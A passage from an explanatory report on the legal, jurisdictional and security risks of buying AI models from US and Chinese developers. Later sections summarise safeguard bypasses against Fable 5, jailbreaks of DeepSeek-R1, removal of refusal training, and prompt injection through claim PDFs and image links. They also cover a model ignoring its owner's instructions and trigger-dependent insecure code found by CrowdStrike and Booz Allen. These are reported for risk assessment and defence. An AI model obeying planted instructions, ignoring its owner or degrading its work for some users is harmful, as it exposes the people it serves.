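The government's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied foreign intelligence services little that they could not get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

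The dispute ended in negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Four days later he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

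Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's export-control bureau, BIS, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that authority. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to justify a restriction on foreigners from every country.

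Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the definition of a release. A person who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The government's best counterargument is that access gradually becomes a transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay rejects this argument because the export rules exclude ordinary compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

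A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, and the legal question remains open. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The government could therefore act just as quickly again.

During those weeks, requests to Fable 5 failed whether the customer had set the location to "us" or "global". Reaching the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud didn't help either, because Anthropic had to restore access there too. A company that wants protection against this kind of interruption needs a different model in reserve, and one from another American developer may not be enough. Semafor reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners.

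Users' nationality is also a problem for American employers with foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. A company that records nationality could ask for a narrower restriction next time, but collecting this information creates privacy and discrimination risks.

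### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had already restricted its customers by ownership, without a government order. It has never sold Claude in China, but subsidiaries of Chinese groups could buy it in countries where it was available. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not offer Claude, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. This made a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore or Ohio ineligible, regardless of where the servers processing its requests were located.

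The company's reasoning closely resembles the argument about American parents and their Munich subsidiaries. It said that Chinese law can compel firms under Chinese control to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that these firms have less chance than American companies of contesting such demands in court. It also feared that they would use Claude to support China's military or to train competing models. A numerical threshold is easy to apply but crude, because an investor with 40% of the shares and the right to appoint the chief executive may have more influence than a passive majority owner. The wider wording about control is presumably meant to catch such cases. An American customer that is sold to a Chinese buyer could therefore lose access to Claude.

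### What this means for US-only inference

With worldwide routing, the American insurer's claim files may pass through a machine that police in another country could seize. The "us" setting prevents this by keeping inference in the United States. It doesn't expose the files to any additional government, since an American court could already order the insurer to produce them. Some foreign exposure remains if the provider's staff abroad can open American logs.

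The Stuttgart company is in nearly the opposite position. Choosing "us" would put its drawings on machines that American police can search and with a provider that American courts can order to produce them. If the prompts contain personal data, the company would also have to rely on the Data Privacy Framework or another lawful basis for the transfer. Using the same provider's European region would keep the drawings off machines in the US, but American courts could still order the provider to produce them, and Anthropic's own API doesn't offer a European region. Adding ZDR would reduce the amount of data an American warrant could reach.

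Moving to a European developer reduces a customer's exposure to American law but does not always end it. Mistral is French, but it sells inference in the United States, so an American court might find that it has jurisdiction over Mistral. The Stuttgart company would be better protected if a German host with no American business ran an open-weight model for it. A foreign government could not then easily order the host to disclose the drawings, or switch off a model whose weights the host had already downloaded. But many of the capable models available for download come from China.

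## Sending data to a China-based developer: the law and the record

The most direct way to use a Chinese model is through its developer's own app or API. The usual case against doing so has four premises:

1. The data reaches China, or a company under Chinese control.
2. That company must cooperate if the Chinese state asks for the data.
3. The state has a reason to ask.
4. The customer would not learn of the demand and could not contest it.

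If all four premises hold, a company that sends a confidential file to DeepSeek lets the Chinese state read it if it chooses. Anyone can check the first premise against the developers' own terms, and the second and fourth largely against Chinese law. The third depends on what is in the file, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

### Where the data goes

DeepSeek is the clearest case because, under its privacy policy, users' data goes to China. DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and other companies in its group may process it for purposes including model training. DeepSeek also asks users not to submit sensitive data, such as health information, so an adjuster who pasted a claimant's hospital bills into the app would be ignoring its instructions.

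DeepSeek has separate terms for business customers of its API. The January 2025 version barred any input that needs an export licence, which rules out the Ohio firm's military gearbox drawings (DeepSeek, 2025). It also capped DeepSeek's liability at 12 months of fees and assigned disputes to the courts in Hangzhou, where the company has its registered office.

Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), a Beijing company runs kimi.com and the Kimi apps and stores personal information "within the territory of the People's Republic of China". Under Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the customer's contract is with a company in Singapore. The Singapore contract doesn't seem to change where the data is stored, since Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, a help page on the international site kimi.ai, gives the location as "within mainland China".

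The Singapore terms are also a poor fit for a business. They allow only personal, research, educational or entertainment use, and they forbid customers to use output about an identifiable person in insurance decisions. Kimi's API is a separate product. In *Data processing & security*, Moonshot AI promises not to train on API customers' text but does not say where it stores data, so a customer would have to ask.

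Alibaba offers much more control. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* describes two settings for Model Studio, its platform for running models. The region determines where Alibaba stores requests and results, and the scope determines where inference runs. A customer can store data in Virginia and confine inference to the United States, which is what American providers sell as US-only inference. In an earlier description of these settings, from March 2026, Alibaba Cloud excluded mainland China from its "International" mode but not from its "Global" one. A customer who picks "Global" should therefore assume that prompts may be processed in China.

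| Service | Where the developer says it keeps or processes data | Does it train on customers' text? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app | China | Yes, with an opt-out |
| Kimi app | Mainland China | Yes, after removing identifying details, with an opt-out on request |
| Kimi API | No location given | No |
| Alibaba Model Studio, Virginia region with US scope | United States | No |

The privacy policy of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's consumer chatbot, allows Alibaba to use "de-identified user content" to improve its models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. Removing a claimant's name from a prompt protects the claimant but not a trade secret, which is in the content that remains.

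Alibaba's contract terms are less reassuring than its region settings. The *Qwen Cloud Customer Agreement* (2026) covers a separate Alibaba Cloud site for its models. Under the agreement, American customers deal with Alibaba Cloud US LLC, which has a Delaware address, but Alibaba may transfer their non-personal data, which would include a machine drawing, to affiliates and subcontractors in other countries. It may disclose customer content to comply with "lawful government requests", which the agreement doesn't limit to any particular government. It may also transfer the whole contract to an affiliate by posting a notice on its website.

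Z.ai has a similar structure. Its *Privacy Policy* makes a Singapore company responsible for the personal data of people who use Z.ai's website and apps.

A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore or Delaware has to obey local law. But as with the American parent and its Munich subsidiary, an order to the parent in Hangzhou can reach the subsidiary's data in Virginia if engineers in Hangzhou can open the subsidiary's files or the parent can replace its directors. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China open European users' data without showing that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. TikTok said the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data.

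The first premise therefore holds in full for the DeepSeek and Kimi apps. For Alibaba's American region, only the second half holds, because the data may never reach China but the group's parent company is Chinese.

### What regulators found

South Korea's privacy regulator produced the most detailed public account of what DeepSeek did with prompts. It found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent South Korean users' data to firms in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had sent prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the firm to improve security and the user experience. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the regulator told it to delete the prompts it had already sent.

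DeepSeek had suspended its app in South Korea during the investigation and resumed service within ten weeks, according to the IAPP, after adding a way to opt out of training. The finding matters to business customers, even though it involves no government, because a customer who had accepted that DeepSeek would hold its prompts could not have known that a second Chinese group was receiving them.

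DeepSeek was much less cooperative in Europe. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service within 72 hours of its first enquiries in January 2025. The company replied that EU law did not apply to it, but every European authority that has considered this claim has rejected it. Investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions. DeepSeek did not appoint an EU representative until late May, after the Greek authority took action. The Italian block was still in force a year after it was imposed.

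In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner notified Apple and Google, under the EU's Digital Services Act, that the DeepSeek app was illegal content because it transferred personal data to China without adequate protection. Both companies declined to remove it. The authorities' leverage probably explains some of the difference between the outcomes in Berlin and South Korea, since South Korea had previously ordered companies to destroy models they had trained on unlawfully obtained data.

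Théodore Christakis, the law professor who wrote the IAPP's analysis, thinks the Berlin commissioner had a legitimate concern but chose a doubtful legal argument. The GDPR's rules on international transfers apply when someone subject to the GDPR sends data to a separate recipient abroad. A person in Berlin who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data to the Chinese company directly. European regulators' guidelines treat that as collection, to which the transfer rules don't apply. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including those on security.

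The Stuttgart machine-tool maker could not use this argument. If its software sends employees' or customers' personal data to DeepSeek's API, the company is the exporter and the transfer rules apply to it. The EU has not formally recognized China's data protection as adequate, so the company would normally need a standard contract with DeepSeek and an assessment of whether Chinese law undermines that contract. It would have to write the assessment itself and defend it to a German regulator.

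### Whether the developer must cooperate

Lithuania's State Security Department states the second premise in its simplest form, that Chinese law entitles the government to data collected by technology companies. The laws are a little more complicated, and scholars disagree about the most cited one.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies that are lawfully doing their work to ask organisations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. The verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require", and translations differ.

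Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires the organisations and individuals concerned to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures". Under another article, a company that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

In 2018, lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese firm working for Huawei, gave American regulators a narrow reading of the intelligence law. They stressed the words "in accordance with the law" and pointed to Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. They argued that nothing in the law allowed the state to make a manufacturer build hidden access into its equipment. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who runs the site China Law Translate, also believes that foreign critics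 make too much of Article 7. In a 2024 essay, he argued that the state's power over companies doesn't depend on this law.

Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, thought in 2017 that China's new intelligence law moved towards obliging people to help gather intelligence. Older Chinese laws had mostly obliged them to help catch spies.

In 2019, Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, responded to Zhong Lun, objecting mainly to its method. A close reading of a statute cannot show what a company may refuse unless the statute effectively restrains the government, and Clarke argued that Chinese law does not restrain the government on matters the leadership considers important.

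Daum and Clarke disagree less than they seem to, since both look past the wording of Article 7 to the state's wider power. A company that wants to know whether DeepSeek could refuse a demand should give that power more weight than the wording. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, then set to be the largest in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A developer that refused a demand could lose its chance of getting licences, computing capacity and permission to list its shares, which would hurt it far more than losing 500,000 yuan.

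The Chinese government denies that it uses companies in this way. In 2019, then-premier Li Keqiang said that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. After several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. The second statement does not rule out demands under Article 35, which would be legal in China.

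Developers' terms add little to this. DeepSeek's API terms of January 2025 provide for keeping records of suspected illegal activity, reporting it to the competent authorities and cooperating with their investigations. Moonshot reminds users that it may process personal information without their consent when necessary for national security or to follow instructions from government authorities. American providers have similar clauses, so the terms don't show that a Chinese developer is handing over data, but they make it hard for one to claim that it would refuse a government request.

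The second premise is therefore sound for a company in mainland China but somewhat weaker for an overseas subsidiary. Zhong Lun argued that the intelligence law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries abroad, but the parent in China would still have to cooperate and could usually obtain the data.

### Courts, notice and published figures

American agencies can also compel access, so the comparison depends heavily on the fourth premise. The two systems differ most in what the company and its customer can do about a demand.

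| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves access? | A judge, for the contents of communications in a criminal case. Under Section 702, a court approves the rules but not each target | The security agencies, under approval procedures that the law does not describe |
| Can the provider object? | Yes, in court | It can complain to the authorities. Neither law gives it a procedure for asking a court to cancel a demand |
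| Will the customer find out? | Often in a criminal case, unless a court forbids it. Rarely in an intelligence case | The provider must keep intelligence work secret |
| Who publishes figures? | The government, on surveillance targets each year, and many providers | The government publishes nothing comparable |

The American safeguards are far from perfect. The surveillance court has approved the great majority of the government's applications, and an intelligence target will probably never find out about the surveillance. The world learned the extent of American collection from Edward Snowden's leaks, not from a transparency report.

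But American companies fight these demands in court and sometimes win, as Microsoft did on appeal in 2016. Outsiders can read the judgment, count the orders and lobby Congress to change the law. DeepSeek's customers have no equivalent safeguards. According to the IAPP's analysis, the company has not addressed possible access by the Chinese authorities. A China-based developer that received an intelligence request could not lawfully publish it.

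A lawsuit would not help much either. Suppose the car insurer suspected that DeepSeek had disclosed its claim files and sued in Ohio. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without the Chinese authorities' approval, so the insurer's access to that evidence would depend on the same government that might have read its files.

American safeguards are also weaker for foreigners, whom the agencies can target under Section 702. For the Stuttgart company, the difference between the United States and China is smaller than American commentators tend to assume. It could still complain to the Data Protection Review Court, however, which has no counterpart in China.

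### What the state might want

Chinese agencies' interest in some kinds of company data is well documented. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain GE Aviation's designs for composite engine fan blades by inviting its engineers to China to give talks. A federal jury in Cincinnati convicted him in 2021. An Ohio firm that makes military helicopter parts can reasonably assume that the ministry would want its drawings.

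Intelligence agencies are also interested in personal records. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing the records of about 145 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax. A single insurance claim is of little use to an intelligence agency, but the insurer's 240,000 claims a year, with names, injuries and hospital bills, are closer to the kind of collection stolen from Equifax.

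All this shows that the Chinese state wants such data, but not that it gets the data by asking AI developers. It might not ask, for two reasons. China wants its models to spread abroad, and a single proven case of a developer handing over foreign customers' prompts would give hesitant governments an excuse to ban those models. Its agencies can also hack foreign companies directly, as they did with Equifax, without putting a Chinese business at risk.

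However, an agency could ask a developer for data with little effort, and the request would be hard to detect. The agency would not need to read millions of prompts to find the useful ones, since the developer could search its accounts for a particular company's email domain. The data would also already be readable. No outsider can say how an agency weighs these considerations, so the third premise remains an inference, strong for gearbox drawings and weak for advertising copy.

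### What the public record shows about access

Much of the public suspicion goes back to one discovery about DeepSeek's website. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the security firm Feroot had found heavily disguised code in its login page that "could send some user login information" to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. A second group of experts confirmed that the code was present. Nobody saw it send anything to China Mobile during test logins from North America, but the testers could not rule out that it did so for other users.

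The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in April 2025. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, its first finding was that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. DeepSeek admits that it sends data to China. The published tests don't fully support the claim about the route, as they found a connection in the code but no actual transfer. The committee's other findings concern propaganda, copying from American models and restricted chips, not where prompts go.

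American officials have also made two serious allegations. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but offered no public evidence. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese government and military access to customer data, including IP addresses and payment records. Alibaba called the claims nonsense, and the newspaper could not verify them. The officials may have had good intelligence that they could not publish, but companies cannot check this and should treat the claims as a reason for caution, not as proof.

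None of these reports or regulators' findings documents a case in which the Chinese state obtained a company's prompts from an AI developer. The lack of documented cases is less reassuring than it would be in a country with public warrants and notice to customers, because a successful request in China would leave almost no public trace.

Older internet services offer better evidence of how such requests work. In 2004 a Chinese journalist, Shi Tao, used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the Communist Party's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's business in China gave the police information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The public knows about Yahoo's part because the verdict mentioned it. An agency that wanted a gearbox design would have no reason to hold a trial, so its request might never become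 public.

The New York Times found from Apple's published figures that, in the three years before China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, Apple contested 42 Chinese demands for the contents of iCloud accounts and supplied none. In the three years after, during which it moved Chinese customers' data to servers run by a state-owned partner, it supplied contents in nine cases and contested only three demands. The numbers are small and cover only Chinese customers, but they show that the state does request data and that a company finds it harder to refuse when its data is in China.

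### The exposed database

A developer can also expose prompts through carelessness. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's app was becoming the most popular in the United States, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories and secret keys for its API. DeepSeek closed the database within about an hour of hearing from Wiz. Wiz's chief technology officer said the database had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

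For a customer with trade secrets, this exposure was worse in one respect than a government demand, because any competitor or criminal could have copied the text. Companies everywhere make this kind of mistake, and Chinese law had nothing to do with it. The incident suggests that DeepSeek had grown faster than its security team. One incident from almost two years ago is weak evidence about DeepSeek's systems now, so a customer considering its API should ask for a recent audit report, as it would with an American provider.

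The security company NowSecure reported that the iPhone version of the app sent some device data without encryption, which would let anyone on the same network read it. Such faults affect employees who install the app, but not software that calls the API.

### Employees who use the tools anyway

A company's files may reach these services even if it decides against using any of them. Many have free browser versions that employees can try without asking permission.

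Harmonic Security's *Code Red?* (2025) tried to measure how much sensitive data employees send to Chinese AI tools. The company, which sells software for controlling employees' use of AI, used its browser extension to observe about 14,000 people, mostly in the United States, for 30 days. In the average company, 7.95% of employees used at least one Chinese AI tool. The 1,059 people who used these tools uploaded a little over 17 megabytes, and Harmonic's software counted 535 exposures of sensitive data, about 85% of them through DeepSeek.

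| Type of data | Share of the 535 exposures |
|---|---|
| Code, access keys and internal logic | 32.8% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 18.2% |
| Personal information | 17.8% |
| Company finances | 14.4% |
| Details about customers | 12.0% |
| Legal papers | 4.9% |

These figures need some caution. Harmonic benefits if readers find them alarming, and its own software classified the data as sensitive. It observed people at organisations that had installed its extension, and these may differ from other organisations. The sample also seems small, since Harmonic reports an average upload of 1.2 megabytes per company and a total of 17 megabytes, which implies about 14 companies. One firm with many Chinese-speaking engineers could change that average substantially.

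Even so, the general finding is plausible, because the tools were free and good at writing code, and developers paste code into whatever tool works. At Harmonic's rate, about 80 people at an insurer with 1,000 employees would use a Chinese tool in a month.

Six months later, Harmonic Security's *A Year after DeepSeek Launch* (2026) repeated the figure of 7.95% as though it described the latest 30 days. Two separate measurements are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so this is probably the old result rather than evidence of a stable trend. The update also adds counts for all of 2025. Kimi had about 700,000 interactions and DeepSeek 200,000, but DeepSeek had more sensitive exposures, about 4,000 to Kimi's 2,800. Roughly one DeepSeek interaction in 50 therefore exposed something sensitive, compared with one in 250 for Kimi. Harmonic attributes the gap to DeepSeek's popularity with programmers.

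Unsanctioned use by an employee is riskier than a company's purchase of the same developer's API. The employee accepts consumer terms, under which DeepSeek and Moonshot may train on what the employee types. The employer has no contract with the developer, no administrative controls and often no idea that the account exists. It may be unable to delete the conversation, because the account belongs to the employee. If the employee submitted a military drawing, the Ohio firm may have to report an unlicensed export made without its knowledge.

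Harmonic advises against blanket bans because employees get around them with personal phones. It instead recommends software that detects and blocks sensitive text, which is a product it sells. The advice is partly right. Blocking DeepSeek's website would not have affected Kimi, which carried more than three times the traffic, and Harmonic was tracking 21 Chinese AI tools by January 2026. But blocking the best-known sites on company laptops takes little effort, and it prevents employees from pasting text into them without realising that they are breaking the rules.

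An approved tool probably does more good than either measure. A programmer who has a capable coding assistant at work has little reason to open a free one. For programmers who specifically want a Chinese model, the company can host the weights itself or use an American provider that hosts them.

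## Running a Chinese model on American servers

Suppose the car insurer summarises its claims with Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, on a machine it rents from an American host in Ohio. The claim files go only to the host. Alibaba has no account for the insurer, and their only contract is the licence that comes with the download. Alibaba also has no logs of the insurer's use, so it would have no prompts to hand over if a Chinese agency demanded them.

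The usual objection to Chinese AI services is that data reaches China or a company under Chinese control. That objection doesn't apply here because the model runs on American servers. The insurer is exposed to the host and to American courts, as it would be with any other model on the same machine. Some developers now require large hosts to negotiate terms, and a host that pays according to its sales may have to report them, so the insurer should ask whether those reports include anything about individual customers.

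The remaining worries concern the model itself, which is the same in Ohio as in Hangzhou.

### Why a model file cannot send data by itself

The host runs the weights using a separate program called an inference engine, which is often open source. The engine turns the claim file into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations to produce a probability for every possible next token. The engine then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. No step contacts another machine, and the weights can't add one that does, because the engine only does arithmetic with them.

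Model files can carry malicious code along with the weights. Older files often use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data, and a program that opens the file may run them. In 2024 the security firm JFrog found about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One of them gave a stranger remote control of any computer that loaded it. The large Chinese developers generally publish in a newer format, safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

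Some models also come with Python code because their design is too new for existing engines. A widely used loading library runs this code only if the programmer turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. A careful host reads the code first and runs only the version it has read, or waits until its engine supports the model without extra code.

Agents, which are models that can use tools, need more care. As with any model, Qwen's web searches can reveal details of a claim to outsiders, by mistake or because somebody hid an instruction in a PDF attached to the claim. Even a plain chat window can leak data if it loads images automatically. The model can write an image link with details of the claim in the address, and the adjuster's browser will send those details to whoever owns that address.

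The standard precautions are the same as for any untrusted software. The host loads only safetensors files, runs the engine in an isolated environment, and blocks outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses. The insurer gives each tool as few permissions as possible and has a person approve anything that sends data out. If the host blocks outgoing traffic properly, even a malicious file can't send the claims anywhere.

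### What the House committees found

In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China began a joint inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen, both Republicans, published the results on 20 November in an announcement titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

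Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on US-based servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, which is much the same work as the insurer's. Qwen is one of 13 AI models that Airbnb uses, according to the Lowy Institute, so the company doesn't depend on Alibaba alone.

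DoorDash said its engineers had tried models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, meaning each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

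Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base. A co-founder of Anysphere then conceded that the company should have mentioned it from the start. Staff said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the finished model. Before then, a programmer whose company banned Chinese models could have broken the rule every day without knowing it.

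Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. The committees conceded, IANS reports, that hosting the models in the United States makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China. Their objections therefore rest mostly on how the models behave and how dependent companies become on them. None of the three companies immediately responded to The Record's request for comment (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

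The committees also cited Chinese military tenders. One, from July, required a cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek, and another was for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection. Some large American companies use the same model families. The tenders are weak evidence of a risk to Airbnb's guests, since they show only that the Chinese military finds the models useful. A cautious American company would also run the models on a network cut off from the internet.

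### How widely companies use Chinese models

Nobody has a complete count of the companies using Chinese models, because a company can download a model without paying or telling anyone. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to the site's figures, which Quartz reported and the committees also used. An earlier count, for the year to August 2025, put the Chinese developers' share at 17.1% and the American developers' share at 15.8%. If the two counts are comparable, the Chinese share more than doubled.

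Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times, while Airbnb could serve every guest from one copy. But other figures suggest that interest in Chinese models is real. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a congressional commission on China, reports that other developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 hosts with headquarters outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

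The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a gateway that publishes how many tokens its customers send to each model. In a study of 100 trillion tokens, it found that Chinese open models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% of usage in some weeks of 2025, though the weekly average was about 13%. Quartz later reported that seven of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in one week were Chinese.

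OpenRouter's data is better than download counts in one way, because it records actual use. It is good evidence of what programmers choose when switching models takes one line of code and they pay by the token. It is much weaker evidence about large companies, which usually buy directly from a developer or cloud provider, or run their own copies. Token counts also overstate some uses. A coding agent that rereads a large program all night may use more tokens than a department of adjusters, and a temporary free offer can raise a model's ranking.

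Nor does the ranking show how much data goes to China, because it groups requests by model and not by host.

In November 2025 the investor Martin Casado estimated an 80% chance that a start-up building on open models was using a Chinese one. Fox News and many others have repeated the figure, which applies only to the minority of start-ups that build on open models.

### What the US standards institute measured

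The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests Chinese models soon after their release. In its 2026 evaluations, these models trailed the best American models by months rather than years.

| Model | Date of test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | Overall ability close to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; hacking ability close to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
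| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits; ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| Z.ai's newest model | September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model for hacking so far |

The DeepSeek result comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the Kimi result comes from a preliminary CAISI test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also describes that model's safeguards and security as mixed. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites the September finding.

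Most of these results concern what a model can do for an attacker. They are alarming but give the insurer little reason to avoid the model, because criminals can download it whatever the insurer does. The same applies to the committees' finding about removing safeguards. Testers cut the rate at which Z.ai's newest model refused harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Anyone with the weights of an American open model can attempt the same thing.

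A buyer should care more about whether a model follows its owner's instructions than about where it runs. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If an insurer gave such a model access to its payment system, running it on American servers would not prevent it from ignoring the insurer's instructions.

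In its April letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cited two older tests of whether outsiders can manipulate a model. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. Anyone could exploit that weakness, and it matters to an insurer because claimants write many of the documents its agent would read.

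In the other test, from January 2025, Cisco used automated jailbreaks to try to get DeepSeek-R1 to answer 50 harmful requests, and succeeded with all of them. The same attacks succeeded 96% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, but only 26% of the time with OpenAI's o1-preview, so the developer's nationality explains little of the difference. The developers have since replaced the models used in both tests, so a company should repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

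### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for a subtler fault in DeepSeek-R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), its researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks and varied the description of who wanted the software. They sent more than 30,000 prompts to each model in the study.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political detail, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. This rise of about eight percentage points is the source of the widely quoted claim that sensitive words make DeepSeek's code "up to 50%" less secure. Programmers should check all of its code anyway, because the model often wrote flawed code without any political trigger.

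The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases. In some of these refusals, its reasoning already contained a plan for a full answer.

CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its own service. The effect must therefore come from the weights, and running them on American servers wouldn't remove it. CrowdStrike suggested that training a model to avoid certain subjects may have taught it to associate them with something bad, which then affected its work in general. It didn't conclude that DeepSeek had caused the effect on purpose.

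The researchers warned that similar biases could affect any language model, but they showed this effect only in DeepSeek-R1, which is almost two years old. The triggers are also rare in most businesses' prompts. A car insurer could go years without mentioning Tibet in a prompt, while a human-rights group that works with Uyghurs would include a trigger in nearly all of its prompts.

### The Booz Allen study

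A more common trigger would be a bigger problem. The American defence contractor Booz Allen reported one in May 2026. Its report *What's in America's Code?* compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 and concludes that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user appears to work for the US government.

The researchers gave each model a programming task, such as building an administration console with a login page, with two versions of the instructions. One version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the other added that the code was for a United States federal agency. They then scored both programs for security flaws, such as passwords written into the code.

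| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the user is a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

All four Chinese models were also more likely to refuse some tasks that Beijing would dislike, such as building an app for Chinese whistleblowers, than matching tasks about Russia. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the code flaws deliberately.

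The headline is broader than the results, because almost all of the effect is in one model. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, performed best overall, so a buyer going only by these results would choose it for secure code.

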